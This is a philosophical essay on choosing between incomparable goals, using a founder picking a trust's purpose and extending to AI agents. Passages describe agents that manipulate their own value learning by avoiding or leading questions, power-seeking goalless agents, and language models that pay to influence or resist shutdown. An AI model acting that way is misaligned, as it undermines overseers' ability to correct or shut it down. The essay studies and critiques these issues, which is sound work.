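If they can't agree, the draw goes ahead, and this can be hard to accept. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine someone with 10% credence that he should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. A draw would give him a 10% chance of having to do it. They also suggest an alternative, doing whatever the draw is most likely to select, and they disagree among themselves about whether randomising is plausible. Under the alternative, the founder would follow the theory with the most credence, so a purpose with 51% credence would get the whole charter.

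### Weights that a decision creates

Every method so far looks for weights that exist before the founder decides, or for a substitute for them. In *Philosophical Explanations*, Robert Nozick (1981) holds instead that reasons don't come with precise weights and that a person gives them weights in the process of deciding. He writes that this process "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them". He compares this to one interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a particle has no definite position until someone measures it.

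The weights then carry over to later decisions. If the founder signs the charter for H, she has given breadth a weight above about 0.54. Suppose her trustees must later choose between one project that scores 8 on breadth and 3 on the other criterion, and another that scores 5 and 6. The first wins whenever breadth has a weight above 0.5, so her decision settles theirs, as a legal precedent would, unless they have a reason to overrule it.

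One objection is that if no reason determines the weights, assigning them is as random as tossing a coin. Nozick replies that the decision can be *self-subsuming*, meaning that it falls under the principle it adopts. Suppose Kate chooses to see herself as someone who puts healing the sick before everything else. That conception determines how much weight she gives her reasons. Those weights make surgery the right career, and they also make it right to choose this conception of herself. Because her decision is an instance of what she has decided, Nozick denies that it is a random fact with no explanation.

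The answer shows how Kate can make sense of her decision afterwards, but it doesn't explain why she made that one. If she had chosen to see herself as someone who puts music first, that conception would have justified itself equally well. Schmidtz's circle of ends had the same limitation. A principle can also apply to itself without being correct. For example, the sentence "Every sentence of exactly eight words is true" has eight words, so it applies to itself, but it is false.

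Bestowed weights have limits. If each criterion must have some weight, no decision could make the trust for counting pebbles better than H or K, because it comes last on both criteria. But the founder is free to decide either way between H and K. She could even set the weight on breadth by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and trustees who followed it from then on would be as consistent as if she had thought about it for a year.

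Nozick could reply that the drawn number doesn't express anyone's idea of a worthwhile life. That difference seems to matter for Kate, who will live by the weights she chooses and may come to see them as her own. (Chang's view that people can create reasons by committing themselves is related.) The difference matters less for the founder, whose weights will bind trustees and affect strangers. A donor who would have given durability more weight can reasonably ask why the founder's decision should settle the matter, and it isn't enough to answer that the decision is justified by the weights it set.

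## Putting off the choice to keep options open

A donor who dislikes the founder's weights might ask why she has to settle them this year. If she doesn't know which purpose is better but might find out, she could delay signing or write a charter that her trustees can change.

*Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, supports this idea with a parable. People have to decide among five alternatives, so they consult wise men. A Christian recommends the first and a Muslim the second, each simply because he believes it is best. A humanist recommends the third because it will do most for people's well-being, progress and freedom. An existentialist thinks everyone should choose for himself, which is no help to someone who has a single charter to sign. A nihilist sees no way to evaluate the alternatives and suggests drawing lots. Then a man in the crowd gets everyone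 to agree on two points, and draws a conclusion:

1. We don't know which alternative is best.
2. We may find out.
3. So the better alternative is the one that leaves us most freedom to change the decision later.

Unlike the nihilist, the bystander gives a reason to prefer one alternative. But his second premise holds in only one of the five situations the founder might be in, the one where a ranking exists and she doesn't know it. In the other four, there is no better purpose for her to discover.

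The post answers that objective values may exist even if nobody has discovered them yet. *orthogonality thesis seems wrong*, a shorter post on the same site, adds that anyone who assumes there are none is arguing from ignorance. That is a fair reason not to rule them out, but it doesn't show that they are likely to exist or that the founder would find them in time to use them.

Her trustees might also change their minds without learning anything. If they come to favour K because most of their friends are scientists, their freedom to amend the charter will have let a bias influence the choice. The argument for waiting therefore holds only if later decisions are better informed.

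### What a year's delay is worth

The bystander also leaves out what the founder gives up by waiting. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that one purpose would do 40 units more good than the other and that research could show which. If so, tossing a coin now gives her an even chance of losing those 40 units, so learning which purpose is better would be worth 20 units to her. Each year of research would also have a 50% chance of finding the answer. Each year that doesn't find it should make her less confident that there is an answer to find.

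| Year of research | Chance that there is an answer to find | Chance of finding it that year | Value of the year's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 25% | 5 |
| Second, if the first fails | 33% | 17% | 3.3 |
| Third, if the second fails | 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Fourth, if the third fails | 11% | 6% | 1.1 |

If each year of delay loses 3 units because the trust's money sits idle, she should research for up to two years and then sign one of the charters. If she had initially thought there was only a 20% chance that an answer existed, she should have signed one at once. A sound argument for waiting can therefore stop applying before she finds an answer, and she would then have to choose between the same two purposes by tossing a coin.

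An amendable charter would let the trust start work while the founder keeps looking, but it has drawbacks. A scientist may refuse to move her family to a laboratory that the trustees could turn into a hospital next year. Trustees who may change the purpose can also end up with a worse one through a series of changes that each look permissible. A charter that allowed amendments only for the first ten years, and only to a purpose that the trustees had found to be better, would keep much of the benefit and avoid the worst of these problems.

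*Alignment is not intelligent*, a companion post signed "DL" and apparently by the same person, gives an example that allows for such drawbacks. A traveller with little space in his backpack finds a mysterious object that might be useful. He should take it only if it is small. Likewise, the founder's freedom to revise is worth keeping when doing so requires little sacrifice.

### Which alternative leaves the most freedom

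Two charters are sometimes easy to compare for how much freedom they leave. If one allows every change that the other allows, it leaves at least as much. Most pairs can't be compared this way. Suppose one draft commits the trust to hospitals but lets the trustees switch among twelve kinds, while another lets them switch only between hardship and knowledge. The first leaves more options, but a founder who is unsure whether hardship matters more than knowledge has more use for the second.

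The number of options also depends on how she describes them. Twelve kinds of hospital are one option if she calls them all "hospitals", just as two drafts of the same purpose could go into a draw as one slip or two. And letting the trustees switch to counting pebbles would add an option that nobody would want.

She could instead weigh each option by the chance that the trustees will need it and by how much good it would then do. That avoids the problem with pebbles, but she would no longer be measuring only freedom. To estimate how much good the trustees would do by switching from hardship to knowledge, she has to compare the two. Except in the easy cases, then, people need to know something about how the alternatives rank before they can apply the bystander's criterion.

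### An agent without a goal

DL draws a much stronger conclusion from the same reasoning. In DL's argument, an intelligent agent with no goal may acquire one later but can't tell which, so it should prepare for as many goals as possible. Since power is useful for most goals, the agent should seek power. An agent that already has a goal should do the same, because its goal may change. DL concludes that this refutes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since intelligence alone would then lead to a particular goal.

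An agent with no goal has no reason to care whether its later goals succeed. It can predict that it may acquire a goal and that power would then be useful, but these predictions give it a reason to act only if it already wants to be ready or to end up choosing correctly. Either desire is itself a goal. It may be a very general one, like Kate's wish to have some career, but the agent in the argument was supposed to have no goals at all.

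One commenter on *Alignment is not intelligent* illustrates this with two examples. Someone who hates chocolate but knows he will love it tomorrow might start collecting it today, because he has wanted to enjoy himself all along and only the means will change. But a kind person with a 1% risk of someday becoming a violent psychopath will avoid learning her neighbours' weaknesses, rather than record them in case she later wants to torture them. She may also warn people about herself. DL replied that it would be reasonable to try to stop yourself but also to order some torture equipment in case you failed. Few people would agree that intelligence requires this.

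DL's own test case is an agent that makes cups and knows that at New Year its goal will change to making paperclips. The only thing it can do is start a paperclip factory. DL thinks an intelligent agent would start the factory early because it knows about the change. The same commenter answered that if the agent's program compares options only by how many cups they produce, every starting time is equally good and the program will select one at random. In the thread under *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, someone else suggested describing the agent as having one unchanging goal of making cups until 2025 and paperclips from then on. An agent with that goal would prepare in advance. So the agent's behavior depends on which of these goals it has, and making it more intelligent won't change one goal into the other.

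The claim about power is also too broad. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad explains that power is "instrumentally convergent" roughly if a wide variety of agents would find it useful for their goals and therefore pursue it. That need not include every agent. One that wants to do as little harm as possible, or to use as few resources as possible, may do worse by its own standard if it acquires power. An agent that might adopt one of these goals later can't prepare for it by seizing resources now, because it will already have done the harm or used the resources by the time it adopts the goal. To decide which goals to prepare for, it would have to weight them, and it has no preferences on which to base the weights.

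Seeking power forever doesn't serve a goal, even when having power would. Gerardus Mercator, another commenter on LessWrong, shows this by scoring an agent's strategies by the expected number of paperclips in existence at each moment, added up over all time. An agent that spends all its effort forever on protecting itself makes no paperclips, so it scores 0. An agent that first tries to make one paperclip, and only then turns to protecting itself, scores p × x, where p is its chance of success and x is the expected time the paperclip would last. This is more than 0. With a 90% chance of making a paperclip that lasts a hundred years, the agent scores 90. It may not survive as long as the first agent, but survival counts toward the score only as a means to paperclips.

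*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) defends a claim related to DL's but more modest. It grants that pure reason can't compel a mind that starts from no assumptions, and argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals favour keeping options open have an evolutionary advantage. That may be true, but a prediction about which goals will become common gives an agent without a goal no reason to adopt one of them.

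None of this affects the founder. Unlike DL's agent, she already has a goal, which is for the trust to do good, so she has a reason to keep her options open while there is something to learn.

### Leaving the goal to a procedure

The designer of an artificial agent can put off choosing its goal by telling the agent how to find it, a method known as indirect specification. She can't just leave the goal blank. Nick Bostrom calls this method "indirect normativity" in "Choosing the criteria for choosing", a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). People in every earlier age held moral beliefs that now look badly mistaken, and ours probably contain mistakes too. A designer who wrote her present beliefs into a powerful agent could make those mistakes permanent. If the agent will be better than she is at finding things out, she can have it work out the goal instead of relying on her own beliefs.

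The best-known procedure of this kind is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, the agent would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would then act where those wishes agreed. The founder could do something similar on a smaller scale by writing a charter that commits the trust to whichever purpose a panel chooses after ten years of study.

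This differs from waiting because the founder finishes her part today. Her charter is as permanent as before, but it fixes a procedure instead of a purpose. She still has to choose that procedure from more than one available.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, shows how hard it is to choose a procedure for idealising someone's values. He examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. For comparison, he imagines a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into the part that fixes its values. Anyone who wanted to make this robot better informed could check that they hadn't changed its goal by reading that part. People have no such part, only a tangle of wishes and habits that the procedure is supposed to turn into a consistent goal. So nobody can test a procedure by checking whether it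 has kept the right goal, because there is no such goal until the procedure is complete.

Different procedures may well produce different goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She would become an egoist and think the book had opened her eyes if the procedure included reading it, but otherwise she would stay an altruist and consider the book brainwashing. Giving her idealised self *all* the information doesn't settle the matter, since the order in which she learned things might affect what she came to value. And if facts can't establish which of two final ends she should prefer, learning more of them won't help her decide.

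She may be as torn about procedures as she was about goals, so asking which one she favours now may not settle the choice. Similarly, a group that can't agree on how to vote isn't helped by a proposal to decide that question using the best voting method. Even if she does favour a procedure, relying on that preference would treat her present opinions about procedures as beyond criticism, although she began by doubting her present opinions. If she asks instead which procedure her idealised self would favour, she first has to say how to idealise herself. A procedure isn't justified just because the person it produces would approve of it, since effective brainwashing would also pass that test.

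The founder's panel faces the same difficulty. Donors might give more weight to breadth of endorsement and choose H, while historians who have seen old trusts become useless might favor durability and choose K. If the founder knows this when she appoints the panel, she is choosing the purpose by choosing the panel's members; otherwise, the purpose depends on appointments she made for other reasons.

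A defender of indirect specification has two good replies. First, the procedures may largely agree, in which case it matters little which one the designer uses. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and thinks even partial agreement would be useful, since hardly any plausible version of himself would end up devoted to eating bricks. Similarly, the panels might disagree about H and K but all reject the trust for counting pebbles. Second, the designer only needs a procedure that is likely to do better than her present opinions, and several may meet that standard. These replies justify using some procedure, but if the acceptable procedures disagree about H and K, selecting one still decides between them. Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves can advise a person, who still has to decide which of them to listen to.

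### An agent that steers its own education

Even a well-chosen procedure can go wrong if the agent can influence the result. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) considers agents that learn their values while acting, for example by asking people questions. Such an agent has some values from the start and can often predict the answers. It may avoid a question whose answer it won't like, ask someone who is tired, or phrase the question in a leading way. Armstrong calls this *motivated value selection*.

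In Armstrong's model, the agent has several candidate utility functions, which are rules for scoring possible worlds. Let u(w) be the score that candidate u gives to world w, and let C(u) be the claim that u is the correct candidate. With evidence e, the agent takes the action a that has the highest value of

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w)].

The inner sum adds up a world's scores under all the candidates, each weighted by the probability that the candidate is correct *in that world*. The outer sum averages the result over the worlds the action might lead to.

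His example comes from a comedy sketch. An agent is evenly divided between valuing cake and valuing death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask beforehand which value is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the three deaths, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 is more than 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. As with rival moral theories, this calculation assumes a common unit, with one cake counting as much as one death. Whether the agent asks depends on how it evaluates what it will do after hearing the answer.

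| How the agent evaluates asking | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By its present, divided values | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have after the answer | 2 | 1.5 |
| By its later values, when it foresees the answer "cake" but is still divided | 1 | 1.5 |
| By its later values, when it foresees "cake" and already accepts it | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the agent expects to bake a cake half the time and cause three deaths half the time, but it counts each result at only half its value, so it refuses to ask. Armstrong traces this error to a small change in the formula that replaces P(C(u) | w) with a probability that doesn't depend on the world. The correct formula gives the second row, where asking is worth 2. The extra 0.5 is the ordinary value of information, which could also justify the founder's first two years of research.

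The correct formula doesn't prevent the problem in the third row. The agent knows that it will hear "cake", but it stays evenly divided until then and can get more by remaining ignorant. Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give to any candidate. If the agent knows that it will soon be certain of cake, it must be certain already, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. Gerardus Mercator made a similar point informally in his exchange with DL, arguing that an agent that predicted it would change its mind would do so at once.

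Even that isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can produce three of one thing and only one of the other, and will learn which before it acts. It expects to produce three, which are worth 1.5 at even odds. Then it hears that a reliable person is about to tell it that the right option is whichever is harder to produce. This news favours neither cake nor death, so the probabilities stay at one half, but the agent now expects to produce one of the right thing instead of three of something that might be right. Its expected score falls to 1, so it has a reason not to listen. The condition must therefore also hold given any fact h:

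E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h).

An agent that satisfies this condition and uses the correct formula can't expect to gain by steering its own values, but it still has the usual reason to learn about them, which is to make better decisions. Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to build such an agent and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

He therefore offers a cruder design. The agent pursues one utility function u until a signal tells it to switch to another, v. At the switch, the design adjusts its score to

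v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails) + a constant from earlier switches.

Suppose the agent expects to score 50 on u if it never switches, and 8 on v if it does. After the switch, its score is v − 8 + 50, which averages 50. If it arranged to switch to an easier goal instead, one on which it expected to score 200, its score would be that goal's score − 200 + 50, which also averages 50. So it gains nothing by blocking the switch, hurrying it, or influencing which goal comes next.

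The drawback is that the agent pursues its present goal as if no change were coming. In DL's example, it would make cups until midnight and would dismantle the paperclip factory if that yielded one more cup. Armstrong acknowledges that the agent will give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. It may also neglect the machinery that updates its values, or build other agents that lack it. The bystander recommended keeping options open for later goals. This design removes any reason to do so, which is how it prevents the agent from steering its education. A designer who wants the agent to preserve those options has to add that preference herself, and Armstrong warns that adding even a preference for learning would upset the balance that makes the agent indifferent.

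## Artificial agents whose objectives cannot be ranked

Armstrong's agents compare outcomes by giving each a single score, as most artificial agents do. Suppose the founder leaves her choice to such an agent and sets its weight on breadth at 0.5. H scores 6 and K scores 6.5, so the agent selects K. Her trustees will see a definite answer, with no sign that a weight of 0.55 would have reversed it.

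No weight would let the agent treat the two purposes as incomparable. If their scores differ, the agent prefers the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, which happens only when the weight is exactly 7/13, the agent treats the purposes as tied, but the founder denied that they are tied.

Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents designed as optimisers can't recognise when options are incomparable, or "incommensurable" in Wang's terms. Wang calls this the Identification Problem. The planning software in a self-driving car, for example, adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then takes the path with the lowest total. Engineers set the weights by trying out test scenarios. According to Wang, nobody claims that these weights express a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk, but they still determine how much risk the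 car accepts for a smoother ride.

Some systems avoid weights by listing every option that no other option dominates. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers, plotted deaths against regional inequality and transport distance, and left policymakers to choose among the undominated policies. This keeps the trade-off visible, but the choice between two options on such a list isn't necessarily hard. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the list, since the cake is better in one respect. Two baskets of fruit that a shopper likes equally could also both be on it.

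### What a recorded choice leaves out

Designers often have an agent learn its weights from people's choices instead of setting them by hand. Wang imagines choosing a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, over one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. The choice could mean any of three things:

- Wang preferred Lisbon.
- Wang found the two incommensurable and picked Lisbon arbitrarily.
- Wang found the choice hard at first and came to prefer Lisbon by thinking about it.

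The record looks the same in all three cases. An agent that learns from it will conclude that the saving mattered more to Wang than the architecture, which is false if Wang picked arbitrarily.

More records might help a little. Someone who makes a new choice each year will sometimes go to Barcelona, and if a small discount there doesn't change how often she goes, the cities are probably not tied. But someone who picked Lisbon once and sticks to it will look as if she prefers it, and someone who is unsure what she prefers may switch as often as someone with no preference. So Wang's conclusion seems right about the data designers usually have.

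Asking people directly is one option, but many surveys force them to choose. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) distinguish two reasons a person might be unable to. You may feel a conflict between strong priorities if a runaway trolley will hit either your mother or 1,000 strangers, but you are indifferent if it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A forced answer hides this difference. In their simulations, a program tried to learn the priorities of simulated people who dealt with indecision in various ways, such as answering at random or with a fixed bias. This caused errors that were large on some measures and modest on others. The program needed considerably fewer questions to learn the priorities accurately when the simulated people could report indecision.

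Wang doubts that adding "incommensurable" as an answer would work, because most people can't reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Flanigan and Si's results partly address this concern, since even a general report of indecision sped up the learning. But a designer who receives only that report still doesn't know whether to treat the options as tied.

Flanigan and Si also show that single comparisons can miss some priorities. Someone who wants a rule to spread harm fairly across groups can't say whom it should spare in one case without knowing whom it spares in the others.

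### Noticing that a choice is hard

Wang suggests giving the agent several scoring rules with slightly different weights and letting it prefer an option only when every rule ranks it higher. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. Suppose the founder's agent uses three different weights on breadth, and H++, a much better draft of H, scores 10 and 6.

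| Choice | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H or K | K | K | H | hard choice |
| H+ or K | K | K | H+ | hard choice |
| H++ or K | H++ | H++ | H++ | prefers H++ |

The agent now behaves as it should according to the small-improvement argument. It is programmed to compare options under every admissible weight, as the founder did earlier.

Wang expects the method to take more time and resources than a single score, and has not tested whether it is feasible. Someone must also choose the range of weights. With weights of 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65, all three rules select H, so the agent does not identify the choice as hard. A range is easier to defend than a single number, but choosing one still requires a judgement about how much breadth matters.

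An agent that recognises a hard choice could ask a person, as Chang recommends, if it has time to wait for the answer, as a trust does and a car in traffic doesn't. The agent could instead pick at random, which is quick and takes little computation. Wang thinks this is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but often inappropriate when more is at stake. Wang also argues that randomising partly cuts the link between an agent's internal states and its actions, which weakens any case for holding the agent accountable. Wang admits that most philosophers doubt there is such a case. Whoever programmed the agent to randomise would still be answerable for that decision.

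The third possibility is for the agent to revise its own objectives until it prefers one option, as Nozick thought people do when they give weights to their reasons. Wang calls the difficulty of building such an agent the Resolution Problem. Some systems adjust their own priorities, but only to serve a goal that people have set. The agent in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026), for example, learned to vary how much it favoured energy over achievement. In more than half of the 15,009 states it passed through over 1,000 trials, its priorities were closest to putting energy first. In about 18% they were closest to putting achievement first, and the rest fell in between. The agent had no single fixed weight, but it learned when to shift its priorities from an outer objective, survival, which supplied the ranking.

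An agent that could resolve hard choices without such an objective might also change its goals to ones its designers would reject. Its decisions would be harder to explain, and people may want to decide some trade-offs themselves. Wang therefore does not take a position on whether anyone should build such an agent.

Language models complicate the argument because they can easily describe a choice as hard. Wang replies that a model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is only playing the part of someone deciding, since it has no interest of its own in good weather or a cheap hotel. This reply is less convincing when the model also acts on the choice by booking the tickets. But there is some evidence that models handle unranked options badly. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models sets of stated preferences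 and asked questions that those preferences did not always answer, querying each model 30 times on each type of question.

Suppose someone ranks four items, and you have to judge whether she would prefer a bundle of her first and fourth choices or a bundle of her second and third. Her ranking alone doesn't settle this, because neither bundle is better item by item. On questions like this, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the top item, even when that was its only item and the other bundle had twenty. Their answers rarely included the caveat that this choice relied on an assumption.

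The models made opposite mistakes when asked whether a list of stated comparisons ranked one item above another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to rank items that the list left unranked. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B tended to stop searching too early and call items incomparable when the list did rank them. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped Gemini, but Claude then chose it even for questions that had an answer. Although the experiment tested reasoning about other people's preferences, and developers have since released stronger models, it gives the founder a reason to check any model's claim that H and K can't be compared.

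### Partly ordered and uncertain objectives

Peter Eckersley had already argued that systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not rank every outcome. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations. The simplest concerns four populations. In P, everyone is very happy. In Q, the same people are slightly happier still, and there are also a great many others whose lives are barely worth living. R has as many people as Q, all equally well off, with lives only a little better than those of the people added in Q. S has as many people as R, each slightly better off, though still barely above the point where life is worth living. Four plausible principles then lead in a circle:

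1. Q is at least as good as P, because adding lives worth living while making everyone else happier doesn't make things worse.
2. R is at least as good as Q, if the added group is large enough, because R is equal and most people are better off in it.
3. S is better than R, because everyone in it is better off.
4. P is at least as good as S, because some population of very happy people is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

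Together these make S better than itself, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four. Eckersley thinks similar conflicts arise in ordinary decisions, such as how a hospital should divide its doctors' time. The theorem doesn't show that H and K are unranked, because their conflict doesn't form such a cycle, but his two proposals apply to them too.

His first proposal is a *partially ordered* objective, which allows two outcomes to be incommensurate instead of ranked or equal. This removes the contradiction only if the agent relaxes at least two of the four principles. If the first three all held, S would be better than P, and the fourth principle would be false rather than uncertain. But if the agent also left Q and R unranked, it could consistently leave P and S unranked.

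When this agent faces H and K, its objective doesn't determine what it should do. Eckersley suggests it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the two as equally good, or do research that might break the tie. He admits none of these is ideal. Doing nothing, for example, would leave the trust's money idle.

Eckersley's second proposal is an *uncertain* objective, which gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Suppose the agent gives H a 70% chance of being better than K. Under one rule he mentions, the agent chooses randomly among the options that are likely enough to be best, in proportion to their probabilities, so it would select H 70% of the time. Under another, it selects the likelier option if the lead is large enough and otherwise asks a person. With a required lead of 20 percentage points, it selects H at 70 to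 30 but asks at 55 to 45.

These rules give more guidance, but like the founder's credences in rival moral theories, they don't help if H and K are incomparable. The two probabilities must add up to 1, and Eckersley represents equality as 50 to 50, so the objective cannot represent the two purposes as incomparable. An agent that reported 50 to 50 might keep looking for evidence of which purpose is better, even though neither is.

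Uncertainty also can't remove the conflict among the principles. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four, so their chances of being violated add up to at least 100%, and at least one principle has a chance of 25% or more. Eckersley proves that for a circle with n steps, the largest chance is at least 1/n. An agent that was 90% confident in each of the four principles would therefore be contradicting itself.

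Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives won't try to disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He does not prove this, and it seems doubtful. An agent unsure whether to relieve hardship or advance knowledge might still want to control more money, which it could use for either.

### Weights that nobody can prove correct

Eckersley leaves room for a correct ranking that nobody knows. Wang instead imagines a case in which all ethical experts are completely certain that no single set of weights is right. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, holds that this is our actual situation. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri argues that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so "there is no right weighting to know". For example, a system that moderates online content has to balance free expression,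 safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. If it keeps a list of undominated policies, it still has to act on one of them, so it must apply a hidden weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person each time.

Spizzirri thinks written principles have the same problem. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. "Be helpful" and "be harmless" conflict whenever a useful answer could be dangerous, and neither principle determines which comes first. During training, the model acquires an implicit weighting of the two that even its designers can't easily inspect. Wang makes a related point about DeepSeek's R1, whose developers describe balancing the model's accuracy against their alignment goals. Developers settle such trade-offs during training.

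A constitution could state an order of priority, which Spizzirri's example leaves out. But if harmlessness always came first, the model would have to refuse any request that carried the slightest risk. If it only usually came first, someone would still have to decide how much help justifies how much risk. Spizzirri argues that principles for resolving conflicts don't solve the problem either, because people disagree about those principles too.

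A designer can accept all this and reply that she needs only defensible weights, not uniquely correct ones. A council can defend a residential speed limit of 20 or 30 miles an hour but not 90, even though no limit is uniquely correct. Similarly, the founder can rule out a weight of 0.01 on breadth, because it would almost ignore what the public thinks, without claiming that 0.5 is uniquely correct. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, recommends a similar division for AI. All systems would meet a "non-negotiable floor" of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which works like a fixed condition, but could differ within a "broad band of legitimate value tradeoffs" above it.

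This is a good answer to the charge that any choice of weights is indefensible. A choice can be defensible even if no weights are correct. But if 0.5 and 0.6 are both defensible, the answer doesn't settle whether to choose H or K, because the two weights select different purposes. The designer can then show that her agent's choice is reasonable, but not that the opposite choice would have been a mistake. She should publish the range she considered as well as the weight she used, so that other people can see which results depend on that weight.

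Spizzirri objects mainly to values that are fixed once and for all. Spizzirri thinks retraining a model every few months doesn't solve this, because the model still pursues a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri instead proposes an agent whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build one. Such an agent would still have to act on the priorities it has at the time.

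### Training an agent to lack a preference

A designer can use a single-number reward to train an agent that *behaves* as if some options were unranked. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) use such a reward to try to train agents that have no preference between running for a longer or shorter time, because an agent that prefers running longer may resist being shut down. By their behavioural definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

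In their simplest tests, the agent moves around a small grid collecting coins. In one grid, it can reach a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4 instead. It plays the same grid many times, and on run i its reward for a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (c / m).

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is how often it has already chosen this length. The constant λ was 0.9. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run worth the same. The other factor rewards variety. If the agent chose the long run in its first two attempts, this factor is 0.9 for a third long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier runs, so it does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting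 the best coin in each run.

On grids they had not seen before, agents trained this way scored about 0.75 for randomness, equivalent to a steady split of 79 to 21, where an even split scores 1. They also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose than agents trained to collect as many coins as possible, by 11% or 18% depending on the training algorithm. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two small language models, using 2,048 training prompts and two tests of 500 prompts each. The first test offered good and bad options of each length. The second let the model accept a lower score at every length to make a later shutdown more likely. This raised its expected score overall, but an agent with no preference about length should refuse because it would score less whichever length occurred.

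| Average probability of | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a longer run | 99.5% → 48.7% | 78.9% → 50.2% |
| Paying to influence shutdown | 62% → 30% | 42% → 23% |

Both models still avoided the bad options almost completely, so they had not just become more random. The second result is more impressive because the training prompts never offered that kind of gamble. But the models still gave a sizeable probability to paying. Llama also overgeneralized and tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length.

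The trained models have the same pattern of preferences as the founder. They choose a good short run over a bad one, as she ranks H+ above H, but treat neither length as better than the other. This counts against any claim that a trained agent must act on a complete ranking. It doesn't solve Wang's Identification Problem, because Cullen and colleagues, not the agents, identified which pairs to leave unranked. They could do so in advance because the length of a run is easy to measure. They also chose the even split. A founder who trained an agent in the same way to divide its choices between hardship and knowledge would first have to choose which split to reward, such as 50 to 50 or 70 to 30.

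## Whether arbitrary choice can be avoided

Every method so far has left the founder with another choice to make, such as who sits on the panel, how to order the list, or how much weight to give breadth. The symmetry proof for positional rules shows why this happens in one narrow case. According to a broader argument, any selection of a terminal goal rests on something arbitrary. Whether that is true, and whether it matters, depends on what "arbitrary" means.

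### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

People call a choice arbitrary when no reason favours the chosen option over the others. They also call it arbitrary when it depends on an irrelevant feature, when it could as easily have been different, or when it is unjustified. These conditions often occur together, so the senses are easy to confuse.

The table separates them, assuming that nothing ranks H and K and that both are better than the trust for counting pebbles.

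| What the founder does | No reason favours the winner | An irrelevant feature decides | Could easily have gone otherwise | Unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches thoroughly, then tosses a coin between H and K | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Searches thoroughly, then takes whichever of H and K comes first in the alphabet | yes | yes | no | no |
| Tosses a coin between H and the pebble trust, and H wins | no | yes | yes | yes |
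| Rejects the pebble trust for H after a chance remark shows her how pointless it is | no | no | yes | no |

The top row matters most because many people assume that a selection is unjustified if no reason favours the option selected. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients who will both die without it. The patients are alike in every way that matters, and she gives the dose to the one in the nearer bed. She had no reason to save that patient rather than the other, but she can justify giving the dose because withholding it would have let both die. Even the strict rule that permits only the best options allows her choice, because the patients' claims are equal.

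### The regress argument

The argument that arbitrariness is unavoidable runs:

1. A selection of a terminal goal is non-arbitrary only if some criterion favours the selected goal.
2. The chooser either selected that criterion or merely found it in place.
3. If she selected it, the same question arises about that selection.
4. If she merely found it in place, relying on it is arbitrary.
5. So every selection of a terminal goal rests on something arbitrary.

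Suppose the founder chooses H because more people would endorse it. If she chose that criterion, she must have had some further standard, perhaps that a trust should respect its donors. If the number of people who would endorse it just struck her as important, she is relying on an attitude she happens to have.

One objection to premise 1 is that good judgement doesn't need a criterion. An experienced editor can see that one poem is better than another, and so have a reason to publish it, without being able to state a rule for what makes it better. This shows that a criterion need not be a stated rule, but it doesn't stop the regress. The editor judges by a trained sensibility, most of which she never chose, and the argument can continue with that sensibility in place of a rule.

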